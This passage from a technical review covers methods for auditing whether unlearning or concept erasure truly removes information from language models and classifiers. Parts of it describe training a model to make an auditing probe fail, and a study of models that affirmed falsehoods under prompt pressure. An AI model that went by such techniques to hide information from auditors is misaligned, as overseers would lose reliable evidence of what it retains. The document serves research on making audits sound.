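| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
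| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes read phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing the same number of dimensions at random. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but that evidence is weak because INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

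The result for phrase boundaries applies only to that layer and task. In these runs, the input included the word the model had to predict. When that word was masked, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

The choice of eraser also affects which layer shows the largest effect. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment layer by layer with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because removing hundreds of dimensions could hurt the model for reasons unrelated to parts of speech.

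Concept scrubbing erases information about a concept from the input to every layer of a model. Researchers used it to erase information about parts of speech from several newer models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

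LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. Erasing that information raised Pythia-12B's loss to 3.20, although guessing from word frequencies alone, with no context, would give 2.66. A model that only lacked information about parts of speech shouldn't do worse than that, so some of the increase must come from later layers receiving hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

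### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the hidden states used to fit it, so a probe's failure on those states is no evidence that it will fail on new text. Suppose the states have 4,096 independent entries with variance 1 in each group, and the true means are 4 apart. With 500 examples per group, the sampling error in the estimated mean difference is about as long as the true difference. Projecting out the estimated difference leaves the best linear probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on new examples. With 50,000 examples per group, the AUROC would still be 0.61. Real hidden states vary mainly in far fewer directions, which should make the problem smaller, but measuring what remains requires a new probe on held-out text. Erasure can work even less well on text from a different source, because the mean difference may change.

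The guarantee also covers only the token positions that the researcher edits. If an eraser removes information about a city's country from the hidden state at the full stop ending a sentence, the hidden state at the city's name still contains it, and later layers can copy it from there. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, so later layers could still copy erased information from them.

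Later layers can also recompute the concept from what remains at the same position, as in the first section's example, where the next layer made the agreement between two entries linearly readable. Elazar and colleagues observed this in BERT. When they erased the 12 part-of-speech tags at one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, probably because the hidden state still identified the word, which usually determines its part of speech. When they masked the word and erased the tags at layer 2, probes at later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

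Concept scrubbing edits the layers in order, fitting each eraser to the states that the already edited layers produce. It does this because erasers fitted separately on the original model could miss information about the concept that later layers rebuild.

None of these edits changes the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the eraser gets the original hidden states, with the concept intact. Unlearning methods try to remove the information from the model itself, which requires changing the weights.

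## Testing whether an unlearned model still holds the information

A developer who says a model has unlearned something may mean that the model no longer outputs it, no longer encodes it, or can't easily relearn it. Prompts test the first claim and probes test the second. The third requires a relearning test, which the next section covers.

A model can stop outputting information and still encode it. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove this for classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. Suppose each hidden state has two entries and the output layer ignores the second. The second entry is always 0 in a retain-only model. If the unlearned model differs only in setting it to 5 for texts in the forget set, the two models give identical outputs, but a probe on that entry identifies the forget set perfectly. An image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of hidden-state entries has many directions that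 its output layer ignores. A language model's vocabulary is usually larger than its hidden state, so its output matrix may not ignore any direction completely, but earlier layers can still hold information that later layers discard.

Removing the direction a probe uses can also leave a model's output almost unchanged. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) found a direction in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that separates texts the model has memorised from paraphrases of them. Projecting out this direction at one layer cut the probe's advantage over its baseline from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts, and the average probability of each token fell by at most about 11%.

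An unlearned model should count as no longer encoding the forget set if it encodes no more about that set than a model trained only on the retained data does. Requiring zero information would be too strict, since a model can often learn or guess the same facts without the deleted documents.

Data-protection law sets a different standard. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. The article doesn't mention trained models. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, does address them. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant,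 given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer has processed data unlawfully, regulators may order remedies up to deletion of the model. These texts concern whether someone could recover personal data, so a probe result is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the legal question.

### What changes the network and what doesn't

A system prompt that forbids a topic and a filter that blocks answers about it both leave the model's weights unchanged, as do the erasers in the previous section. When these measures are removed, a probe scores exactly the same as before. They can protect a model that users reach only through the developer's own service, but they offer no protection once someone else has the weights.

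Unlearning methods change the weights. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, making the forget set less likely with each step. Gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on text the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget set, but minimises

−(2/β) · log σ(−βr)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and r is the log-probability of the text under the current model minus its log-probability under the original. The slope with respect to r is 2σ(βr), so the push starts at full strength and fades as the text becomes less likely. SimNPO is a variant of the method. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states of forget-set texts towards a random vector and tries to keep the others in place.

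Gradient ascent has no such limit and can severely damage the model. When Rupa and Andy used it on Pythia-70M, the average log-probability per token of the memorised texts fell by 62 nats (units of natural logarithm), but the model's perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 10,199. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. NPO lowered the log-probability by 19 nats and raised perplexity to 491. RMU lowered the log-probability by only 0.02 nats and still raised perplexity to 285, so changing hidden states doesn't guarantee that the model stops reproducing the text.

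### The audit in order

1. Obtain the original model and a retain-only model. The second should differ from the first only in the missing data. Several copies trained from different random starts show how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Choose the facts, and hold some out by subject. If one question about an author is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can succeed by remembering the name. The label should match the claim, so a claim about birthplaces needs a probe that predicts birthplaces, not membership in the forget set.
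3. Fit fresh probes at every layer of all three models, using the same texts, token position and penalty on the weights. Add some facts that the model was supposed to keep. If the probes fail on those too, the test is too weak or the unlearning has damaged the model.
4. Use the retain-only model's score as the baseline.
5. Correct for the number of tests. With 32 layers and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81% if the layers were independent.
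6. Report all three models' scores at every layer, with their uncertainty and the kind of probe.

For step 5, the auditor can shuffle the labels many times, refitting the probes at every layer and recording the highest score each time. The highest score on the real labels should beat at least 95% of these. This correctly accounts for related layers, but it only tests whether the score is above chance. To test whether it is above the baseline, the auditor can treat each retain-only model in turn as the unlearned one and record its largest difference from the others at any layer. The unlearned model's largest difference should be clearly larger than these.

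One number summarises how much of the original signal remains:

share remaining = (unlearned − retain-only) / (original − retain-only)

If the probe scores 0.90 in the original model, 0.70 in the retain-only model and 0.75 after unlearning, the share is 25% (0.05 of the 0.20 gap). The share is unstable when the original model scores barely higher than the retain-only model, because there is little difference to measure.

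The retain-only model is usually the hardest to obtain, because retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive. Researchers often fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove some of them, so that a retain-only model requires only another round of fine-tuning. But results from such tests may not apply to facts learned in the main training run. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it had memorised an inserted string, then applied a probe that could recognise naturally memorised text. At every layer, the probe scored the string at or barely above 0.5. A probe trained on several inserted strings didn't recognise another inserted string either.

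An auditor who has no retain-only model could estimate the baseline from similar facts that the original model was not trained on, such as details of newly invented people. This estimate accounts for what a probe can predict from names and wording, but not for what the model could have learned about the real subjects from the remaining data.

### An image classifier with one class removed

Yong and colleagues show that chance can be a misleading baseline. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used seven methods to make the network forget one class, aeroplanes. They then froze each network, fitted a new linear classifier to its last hidden states using all ten original labels, and measured what share of aeroplanes it recognised, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

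| Model | Aeroplanes, own output | Aeroplanes, probe | Other classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0.0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
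| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The retrained network recognised 45.1% of aeroplanes, although it had never trained on any from this dataset. Features that help to distinguish birds, ships and lorries evidently help to recognise aeroplanes too. The network had also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, which may have supplied more useful features. An auditor who compared the probe's accuracy with chance would conclude that even this network had failed to forget aeroplanes.

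Measured against the retrained network, SSD and POUR-D kept 47% of the original signal, Amnesiac kept 56% and POUR-P kept 72%, although all four had almost completely stopped naming aeroplanes. The two POUR methods are designed to change hidden states, but that didn't bring their probe scores closer to the baseline. UNSIR came fairly close to the baseline, but it also made the network worse at recognising the other classes, so its low score reflects general damage more than selective forgetting. This is why step 3 includes facts that the model should keep.

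SCRUB matched the retrained network within one percentage point, but its hidden states could still differ. Yong and colleagues also compared networks by centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same images. On aeroplanes, pairs drawn from ten retrained networks scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while SCRUB averaged 0.52 against those networks. SCRUB had therefore produced an arrangement that retraining wouldn't, though the difference needn't consist of information about aeroplanes.

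The ten retrained networks give some idea of normal variation but are too few for a strict significance test, since an eleventh would be the most extreme in a given direction one time in eleven. The gap for SCRUB is wide enough that this hardly matters. The probe results are less certain because the table has only one retrained network, so the spread around 45.1% is unknown. A difference of 25 points or more is unlikely to come from the random start alone, but the one-point difference for SCRUB can't be interpreted. The probe scores also appear to come from images used to fit the probe, but with 50,000 images and a few hundred entries per hidden state, that should have inflated them only slightly.

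### Splitting the information into unlearned and residual parts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the original and the unlearned model text by text. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. Let B be the text's hidden state in the original model and U its hidden state in the unlearned one. Some information about Y may be available only from B, some only from U, and some from either. A fourth part may appear only when a reader combines the two. Goel and colleagues call the part found only in B "unlearned" and the part available from either "residual", so that

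I(Y; B) = unlearned + residual

To estimate the residual part, they fit two logistic regressions at the final layer, f₁ on the original model's hidden states and f₂ on the unlearned model's. Training minimises

½ · loss(f₁) + ½ · loss(f₂) + β · average |f₁(B) − f₂(U)|

The last term penalises disagreement between the probes, so information counts as shared only if both can use it to make the same prediction. The residual is the entropy of Y minus the average of the two losses. Subtracting the residual from I(Y; B) gives the unlearned part.

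The main experiments use TOFU, a benchmark with profiles of 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's popular book, the original model's probe gave a probability of 0.95 that the text belonged to the forget set, and the unlearned model's probe gave 0.17. For a question about Xin Lee Williams's writing style, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85. Under this method, the first case counts as successful forgetting and the second as residual information.

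The table gives the results for Llama 8B, in bits. The output score measures how closely a model's answers match those of a retain-only model. Each sum is the unlearned part plus the residual. The sums for Gemma 9B and Qwen 7B are included for comparison.

| Method | Output score | Unlearned | Residual | Sum | Sum, Gemma | Sum, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
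| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – | – | – |

If the two classes are equally common and the probe is equally confident about every text, a residual of 0.41 bits corresponds to 86% accuracy, 0.08 bits to about 67% and 0.002 bits to 53%. On these figures, gradient ascent left most of the information in place and RMU removed most of it. Goel and colleagues argue that output scores overstate forgetting. The clearest support comes from Gemma, where NPO had a better output score than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but left three times as much residual information. But on Qwen, the methods rank in the same order on both measures.

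The unlearned and residual parts should add up to I(Y; B), which is the same for every method because they all started from the same original model. But for Llama the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and the other two models show the same rise from gradient ascent to RMU. Goel and colleagues don't explain this. Underestimating the residual wouldn't cause it, because the unlearned part would grow by the same amount. They may have estimated I(Y; B) separately for each method, perhaps from a probe that already had to agree with the unlearned model's probe. Whatever the cause, the "unlearned" column isn't comparable across methods. If the true total for Llama were 0.89 bits, gradient ascent would have removed 0.48 bits, not 0.22.

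It is also unclear what information the probes use. TOFU's original model was trained on all 200 authors, so training history doesn't distinguish the authors it must forget from those it may keep. If the probe's negative examples come from the retained authors, as the paper's examples suggest, the probe must be using something else, most obviously the names. The probe could use names if the same authors appeared in both its training and test questions, but Goel and colleagues don't say whether they did. But a probe could also read names from a retrained model, so that model's residual should then be well above 0.002 bits. A near-zero result would make more sense if the negatives were texts that neither model had seen. Until someone clarifies this, the retrained model's score supports the method less than it appears to.

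Even taken at face value, the residual is a one-sided test. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound because a limited probe can only miss information. If the loss is measured on fresh texts, a high residual is good evidence that some information survived. A low residual could mean that the information has moved to a form or layer that these probes don't read, a particular concern for RMU because it deliberately scrambles hidden states. The scores do seem to track something real, since they correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test. But they measure membership in the forget set, and a probe can classify a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa as forget-set material without being able to identify her book.

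### Leaving out one memorised text at a time

Rupa and Andy test for a general sign of memorisation, which a probe can't find by remembering names. They collected texts that a model could recite, mostly software licences and other boilerplate, and wrote a paraphrase of each in a similar style. They train the probe on all but one of these pairs, then test whether it can tell the remaining memorised text from its paraphrase. Each text appears after 24 different neutral openings, and the probe reads the text's last token. An outside auditor could use this method with only the unlearned model's weights, because it doesn't need the original model or a retain-only model.

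A paraphrase differs from the original text in more than whether the model has memorised it, so Rupa and Andy wrote a second paraphrase of each text and repeated the procedure with the two paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. The probe's accuracy on this baseline was far above 0.5 in some models, reaching about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B. Subtracting the baseline from the probe's accuracy on the original texts and their paraphrases gave an average gap over layers of 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B.

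The second paraphrase may not remove enough of the effect of wording. The MIT software licence begins "Permission is hereby granted". Its first paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied" and its second "Authorization is hereby withheld". A probe that detects the difference between granting and refusing could help separate the original from the first paraphrase, but not the two paraphrases from each other. If similar wording differences run through the other pairs, they will be counted as memorisation. In a stricter test on Pythia-70M, memorised and control continuations shared an opening and had similar vocabulary, and accuracy across the layers was only 0.59 to 0.73, though still above chance.

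A randomly initialised Pythia-70M, which had memorised nothing, also had a positive gap. It averaged 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same texts, so more than half of the average gap doesn't depend on training. The later layers provide much better evidence of memorisation than the average does, because the untrained model's gap was largest at the first layer (0.33) and slightly negative at the last, while the trained model's peaked at 0.64 at layer 4 and was still 0.24 at the last. GPT-2 Medium's average gap of 0.19 is no higher than the untrained Pythia's, so interpreting it would require a comparison with an untrained GPT-2. However, its gap was largest at layer 21 of 24, where an untrained model would probably have little gap.

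Rupa and Andy also drew 30 memorised texts and a set of controls from the Pile, the collection Pythia was trained on. The model reproduced 98% of the tokens in the memorised texts and 35% in the controls. The probe's gap between the two groups peaked at 0.41. Since both groups were in the training data, this probe distinguishes text the model can reproduce from text it can't. An auditor couldn't use it to determine whether the model had been trained on a document it had memorised only loosely.

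### What the leave-one-out probe finds after unlearning

On Pythia-70M, the probe's accuracy at the last layer hardly changed after unlearning. It was 0.929 in the original model and after gradient ascent, NPO and training to answer "I don't know", and 0.857 after RMU. These scores equal 13 and 12 correct out of 14, consistent with seven memorised texts and seven paraphrases. With so few texts, a probe can easily score high by chance. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times and kept the best of five layers each time, 5% of the results were at or above about 0.929. That threshold is too strict for a single layer chosen in advance, but the comparison still can't show much about how the methods differ.

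A small transformer trained to recite nine invented secrets gives clearer evidence, because it can be compared with something close to a retain-only model. Rupa and Andy trained a second network on the same openings but with a different random continuation each time, so that it never memorised one. They then trained the first network to imitate the second. The lowest probability the first network gave to any secret fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, though the probabilities of the other secrets may have fallen less. Its perplexity on other text stayed at about 1.40. At each network's best layer, the probe scored 1.000 on the original network, 0.922 on the imitator and 0.661 on the network that had never memorised the secrets. By the earlier formula, about 77% of the signal remained. MEMIT, which edits the weights thought to store an association, left the score at 1.000. The network had only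 about 800,000 parameters, so it is unknown how far these results extend to large models.

### Old probes and refitted probes

An auditor can apply the probe fitted on the original model to test whether the information is still where it was, or fit a new probe after unlearning to test whether any direction at that layer reveals it.

Suppose a fact adds (1, 0) to the original model's hidden state. If unlearning changes this to (0, 1), the old probe's AUROC drops to 0.5. If unlearning changes it to (−1, 0), the old probe ranks everything in reverse. A refitted probe does as well as before in both cases, so an audit that used only the old probe could report that the information was removed when it was still there in a different direction. The old probe is still useful for comparison with the refitted one. If both work, the unlearning barely changed that layer. If only the refitted one works,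 the layer changed but kept the information.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports a change of this kind. They trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to stop affirming falsehoods under pressure from the prompt. Deceptive answers on held-out questions fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ-32B and from 50.4% to 2.5% in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After the training, probes that needed no labels could still detect the pressure in the hidden states. The training had added an opposing shift in the late layers, which apparently cancelled the effect of the pressure without erasing the information about it. Someone using a late-layer probe trained before unlearning could easily mistake such a shift for removal.

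This isn't failed unlearning, because the pressure is part of the prompt, and a model that couldn't represent it would also struggle with legitimate instructions given in the same way. Tang and Khanna wanted the models to notice the pressure and answer truthfully anyway. But if a developer claims to have deleted a fact, detecting it above the retain-only baseline would count against that claim.

### When a refitted probe scores below chance

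Rupa and Andy also trained models to make their probe fail. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, repeatedly fits a probe and trains the model so that the probe gives each memorised text the same score as its paraphrase. On Pythia-70M, it lowered the average log-probability of the memorised texts by 3.25 nats per token and raised perplexity on other text only from 191 to 216.

A new leave-one-out probe then misclassified every held-out text at the last layer, for an accuracy of 0.000. Reversing its predictions would make them all correct, but an auditor looking for a low score would report complete removal. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher, which turns 0.000 into 1.000. In a separate evaluation with four training runs, the average accuracy was 0.107, or 0.893 after this correction.

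The correction also raises the score of an uninformative probe. With seven texts, such a probe averages 0.656 after correction, so the auditor has to compare the result with corrected scores from shuffled labels.

Rupa and Andy interpret the below-chance score as a reversed readout. But a simple reversal would affect only an old probe, since a new one would reverse its weights to match. For a refitted probe to fail this consistently, each held-out pair must differ in the opposite way from the pairs used for training. Successful alignment could produce exactly that. Let dᵢ be the hidden state of memorised text i minus that of its paraphrase. If alignment makes the two groups' means equal, the n differences add up to zero. A mean-difference probe fitted without pair j then has weights

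w = −dⱼ / (n − 1)

The probe always scores the memorised text in pair j lower than its paraphrase, by ‖dⱼ‖²/(n − 1). For example, suppose three pairs differ by 3, −1 and −2 along one direction. Without the first pair, the average is −1.5, so the probe predicts a negative difference when the actual difference is 3. It also gets the sign wrong for the other two pairs. Reversing its predictions gives a perfect ranking, although these pairs have no consistent difference that could identify a new memorised text.

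This may explain only part of the result, because the alignment doesn't make the means exactly equal and logistic regression isn't a mean-difference probe. Testing memorised texts that weren't used in the alignment could show how much it explains. If the corrected score stayed high on those texts, the model would have kept a general sign of memorisation. If it fell to chance, the 1.000 would come mostly from leaving out one pair at a time.

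Other readouts provide better evidence that some information survived. The alignment constrained only the last token of each text. When Rupa and Andy averaged the hidden states over all tokens, a new logistic regression reached corrected accuracies of 0.914 to 0.955 in the middle layers. Repeating the alignment on the averaged states lowered that probe's accuracy to between 0.548 and 0.568. But the best non-linear classifiers still reached 0.70 to 0.79 at those layers, and the corrected accuracy at the last layer was back at 0.929.

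## What a passed or failed audit proves about removal

An audit of an unlearned model can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the probe recovers answers it could have recovered even if the model had never trained on the forget set. In a false pass, the model still has the information but the probe can't read it. Comparing the model with a retain-only model catches most false alarms, but finding false passes takes a different kind of test.

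### False alarms

A probe trained on some of the deleted answers can learn to guess the others. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar effect with TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never seen their answers. They conclude that the invented authors share patterns that make some answers guessable. The model may also have become better at multiple-choice questions in general. A linear probe is less flexible than a whole model, but it can use the same patterns.

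The answer can also follow from facts the model was allowed to keep. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unlearned model that can't state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. A model can also infer the deleted fact itself, such as a person's birthplace from their name, which is one reason to use the retain-only model's score as the baseline.

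Adversarial prompts raise the same problem. Feng and colleagues discuss an attack that searches for a 100-token prompt that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimate that encoding the answers recovered in one published attack would take about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could contain the answers, but this doesn't show that it does. For more direct evidence, they fine-tuned a model until it had memorised a test set, then optimised a prompt on that model using seven of the questions. The same prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried some information about the test, or it may just have helped the model with multiple-choice questions.

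### False passes

Information can survive in a form that a linear probe can't read, as in the four-cluster example from the section on erasure, or at a layer or token that the auditor didn't test. It can also survive under different wording. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that matched a retrained model on the phrasings used during unlearning. These models assigned reworded versions of the deleted facts a higher log-probability than a model that had never learned them did, by an average of 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17 in probability.

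An audit's result also depends on the type of question it uses. Qian and colleagues measured the share of a model's original accuracy that was lost after unlearning. For NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 71.9% on direct questions but only 26.8% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. An auditor who used only direct questions would have overestimated the forgetting. Another method, however, raised accuracy on the backward questions by 44%, so unlearning must also change how well a model reasons or guesses. Differences between question types therefore don't reflect only what the model has retained.

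### A trained decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that earlier audits used probes that were too narrow. They start with a theorem that puts numbers on the previous section's example of an output layer that ignores one entry of the hidden state. Let S be a secret, C the text so far, R the final hidden state and Z the next token. The secret shifts R along some direction to an average position μ, with noise of variance τ² around it. Moving one unit in that direction changes the tokens' scores by at most ε, apart from a constant added to every score, which has no effect on the probabilities. Then

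I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Here N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals its variance if μ is normally distributed. If that variance is 9, the noise has variance 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state holds at least 1.66 bits about the secret, while the output reveals at most 0.0013 bits.

The two bounds measure slightly different things, because only the second holds the text C fixed. A model computes its output probabilities from C, so once C is fixed, the output gives no further information about S, even if the model outputs the secret word for word. But the same proof works without fixing C, so the conclusion still holds. The first bound is also zero for any secret with a fixed list of possible values, such as yes or no, although the earlier two-entry example covers that case. The theorem doesn't show whether unlearning methods hide information in this way.

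Reisizadeh and colleagues froze each unlearned model and trained a decoder for every layer on 80% of the forget-set questions, then tested it on the other 20%. Each decoder is a single matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and it starts as a copy of the model's own output matrix. It is therefore still a linear reader, but a very large one, with about 260 million weights for Llama-3.2-1B. It generates an answer one token at a time, and the model's layers up to the one being decoded process each new token before the decoder predicts the next.

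The result for RMU on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, contrasts most sharply with earlier audits. RMU had cut the model's accuracy to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Linear probes that chose among the listed answers had also found little at RMU's layers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the options and had their decoder write the answer, RMU leaked substantially more than either of the other methods. Since both kinds of probe are linear, this doesn't show that the knowledge had moved into a non-linear form. Unlearning can defeat the multiple-choice probe just by disrupting the ranking of four options at one position, whereas the decoder can use anything that helps to predict any word of the answer.

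That breadth also makes false alarms more likely, and the study does little to rule them out. It doesn't report testing the decoder on a model trained only on the retain set. TOFU's forget set has 20 questions on each of 20 authors, and the researchers don't say that they kept all of an author's questions on the same side of the train-test split. A random split would put about 16 questions per author in the training set, so the decoder could learn an author's genre or country before the test.

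The study's main example shows how an answer can be inferred from related facts. A news article in another forget set mentions the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, SimNPO and a third method, SAM, the models answered 2004, 2000 and 2001. Decoders at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, in all three cases. But John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was world news, so a model that had never seen the article might well have placed the party in the same year. The study is good evidence that multiple-choice probes can miss something, but weak evidence about how much of what the decoders found came from the forget set.

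### Activation patching

Patching avoids one source of false alarms because it doesn't require training a probe. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) feed the original model a question with its correct answer. At one layer, they take the hidden states from which the model predicts the answer and replace them with the corresponding states from a second model. If the replacement states still contain the fact, the original model's later layers can use it and the answer stays probable. Otherwise, the answer's log-probability drops.

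They do this first with the retain-only model as the source and then with the unlearned one. The share erased at a layer is

(drop with unlearned states) / (drop with retain-only states)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The overall score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers where the retain-only drop is large and skipping those where it is 0.05 or less. A score of 1 means that patching in the unlearned model's states hurts as much as patching in the states of a model that never learned the fact.

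The table shows some of the layers for one TOFU fact, the answer "historical fiction", in a model trained to say "I don't know". The last column gives the same calculation for the logit lens.

| Layer | Drop, retain-only | Drop, unlearned | Share erased, patching | Share erased, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
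| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Overall | | | 0.209 | 0.801 |

An auditor who relied on the logit lens would have passed this model. According to Lee, Kim and Jo, this is because unlearning shifted the middle-layer states so that the fixed output matrix could no longer decode them, while the original model's later layers still could.

In a validation test, the score separated 30 models trained on data that included the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens. The best cutoff was 0.77. Scores were also lower for models that had trained on more of the forget set. They were between 0.46 and 0.50 for models trained on half of it, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for models trained on 90%.

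A model's average score can hide large differences between facts. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other kind of answer, so an auditor should report each kind separately. An auditor without a retain-only model can still rank models by the drop with unlearned states, and the ranking is almost the same as it would be with one (rank correlation 0.994), but the auditor can't tell how large a drop would count as removal.

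Patching can also produce a false pass, because it relies on the original model to read the patched activations. If unlearning rewrites a fact in a form that the original model's later layers can't use, the fact will look erased even if a new probe or a little fine-tuning could recover it. The best model produced by UNDIAL, an unlearning method, scored 0.871 on the patching test, well above the cutoff. It scored only 0.091 on a membership test, where 1 means that the model is indistinguishable from one trained only on the retained data. The membership test also penalises forgetting too much, so the low score doesn't prove that the model retained the facts, but it does show that the model still differed from a retain-only model on the forget set. The patching cutoff was set using models that had or hadn't been trained on the data, and nobody had tried to hide the information in them.

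### Relearning tests

A relearning test checks whether fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts brings back the others. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests facts that can't be guessed from the ones used for fine-tuning. For information learned in the main training run, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The results also suggest that tests on facts added by later fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

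The main control is to fine-tune a retain-only model in the same way. Suppose an unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts rises from 10% to 60%, and a retain-only model's rises from 10% to 35%. The retain-only model's 25-point gain must come from new learning, such as picking up the patterns Feng and colleagues found in TOFU. Only the remaining 25 points of the unlearned model's 50-point gain are evidence that it still had the information.

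Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning results lack this control. They fine-tuned each model on a small part of the forget set and then scored it on the forget set, so the fine-tuning may have taught some of the recovered answers. One unlearned model scored 31.9 on TOFU after fine-tuning, higher than the original model's 26.7, which suggests that the fine-tuning added knowledge as well as restoring it.

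Fine-tuning on other material gives more convincing evidence. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous biology. Fine-tuning it on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on questions about that biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost the original 64.4%. Those five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

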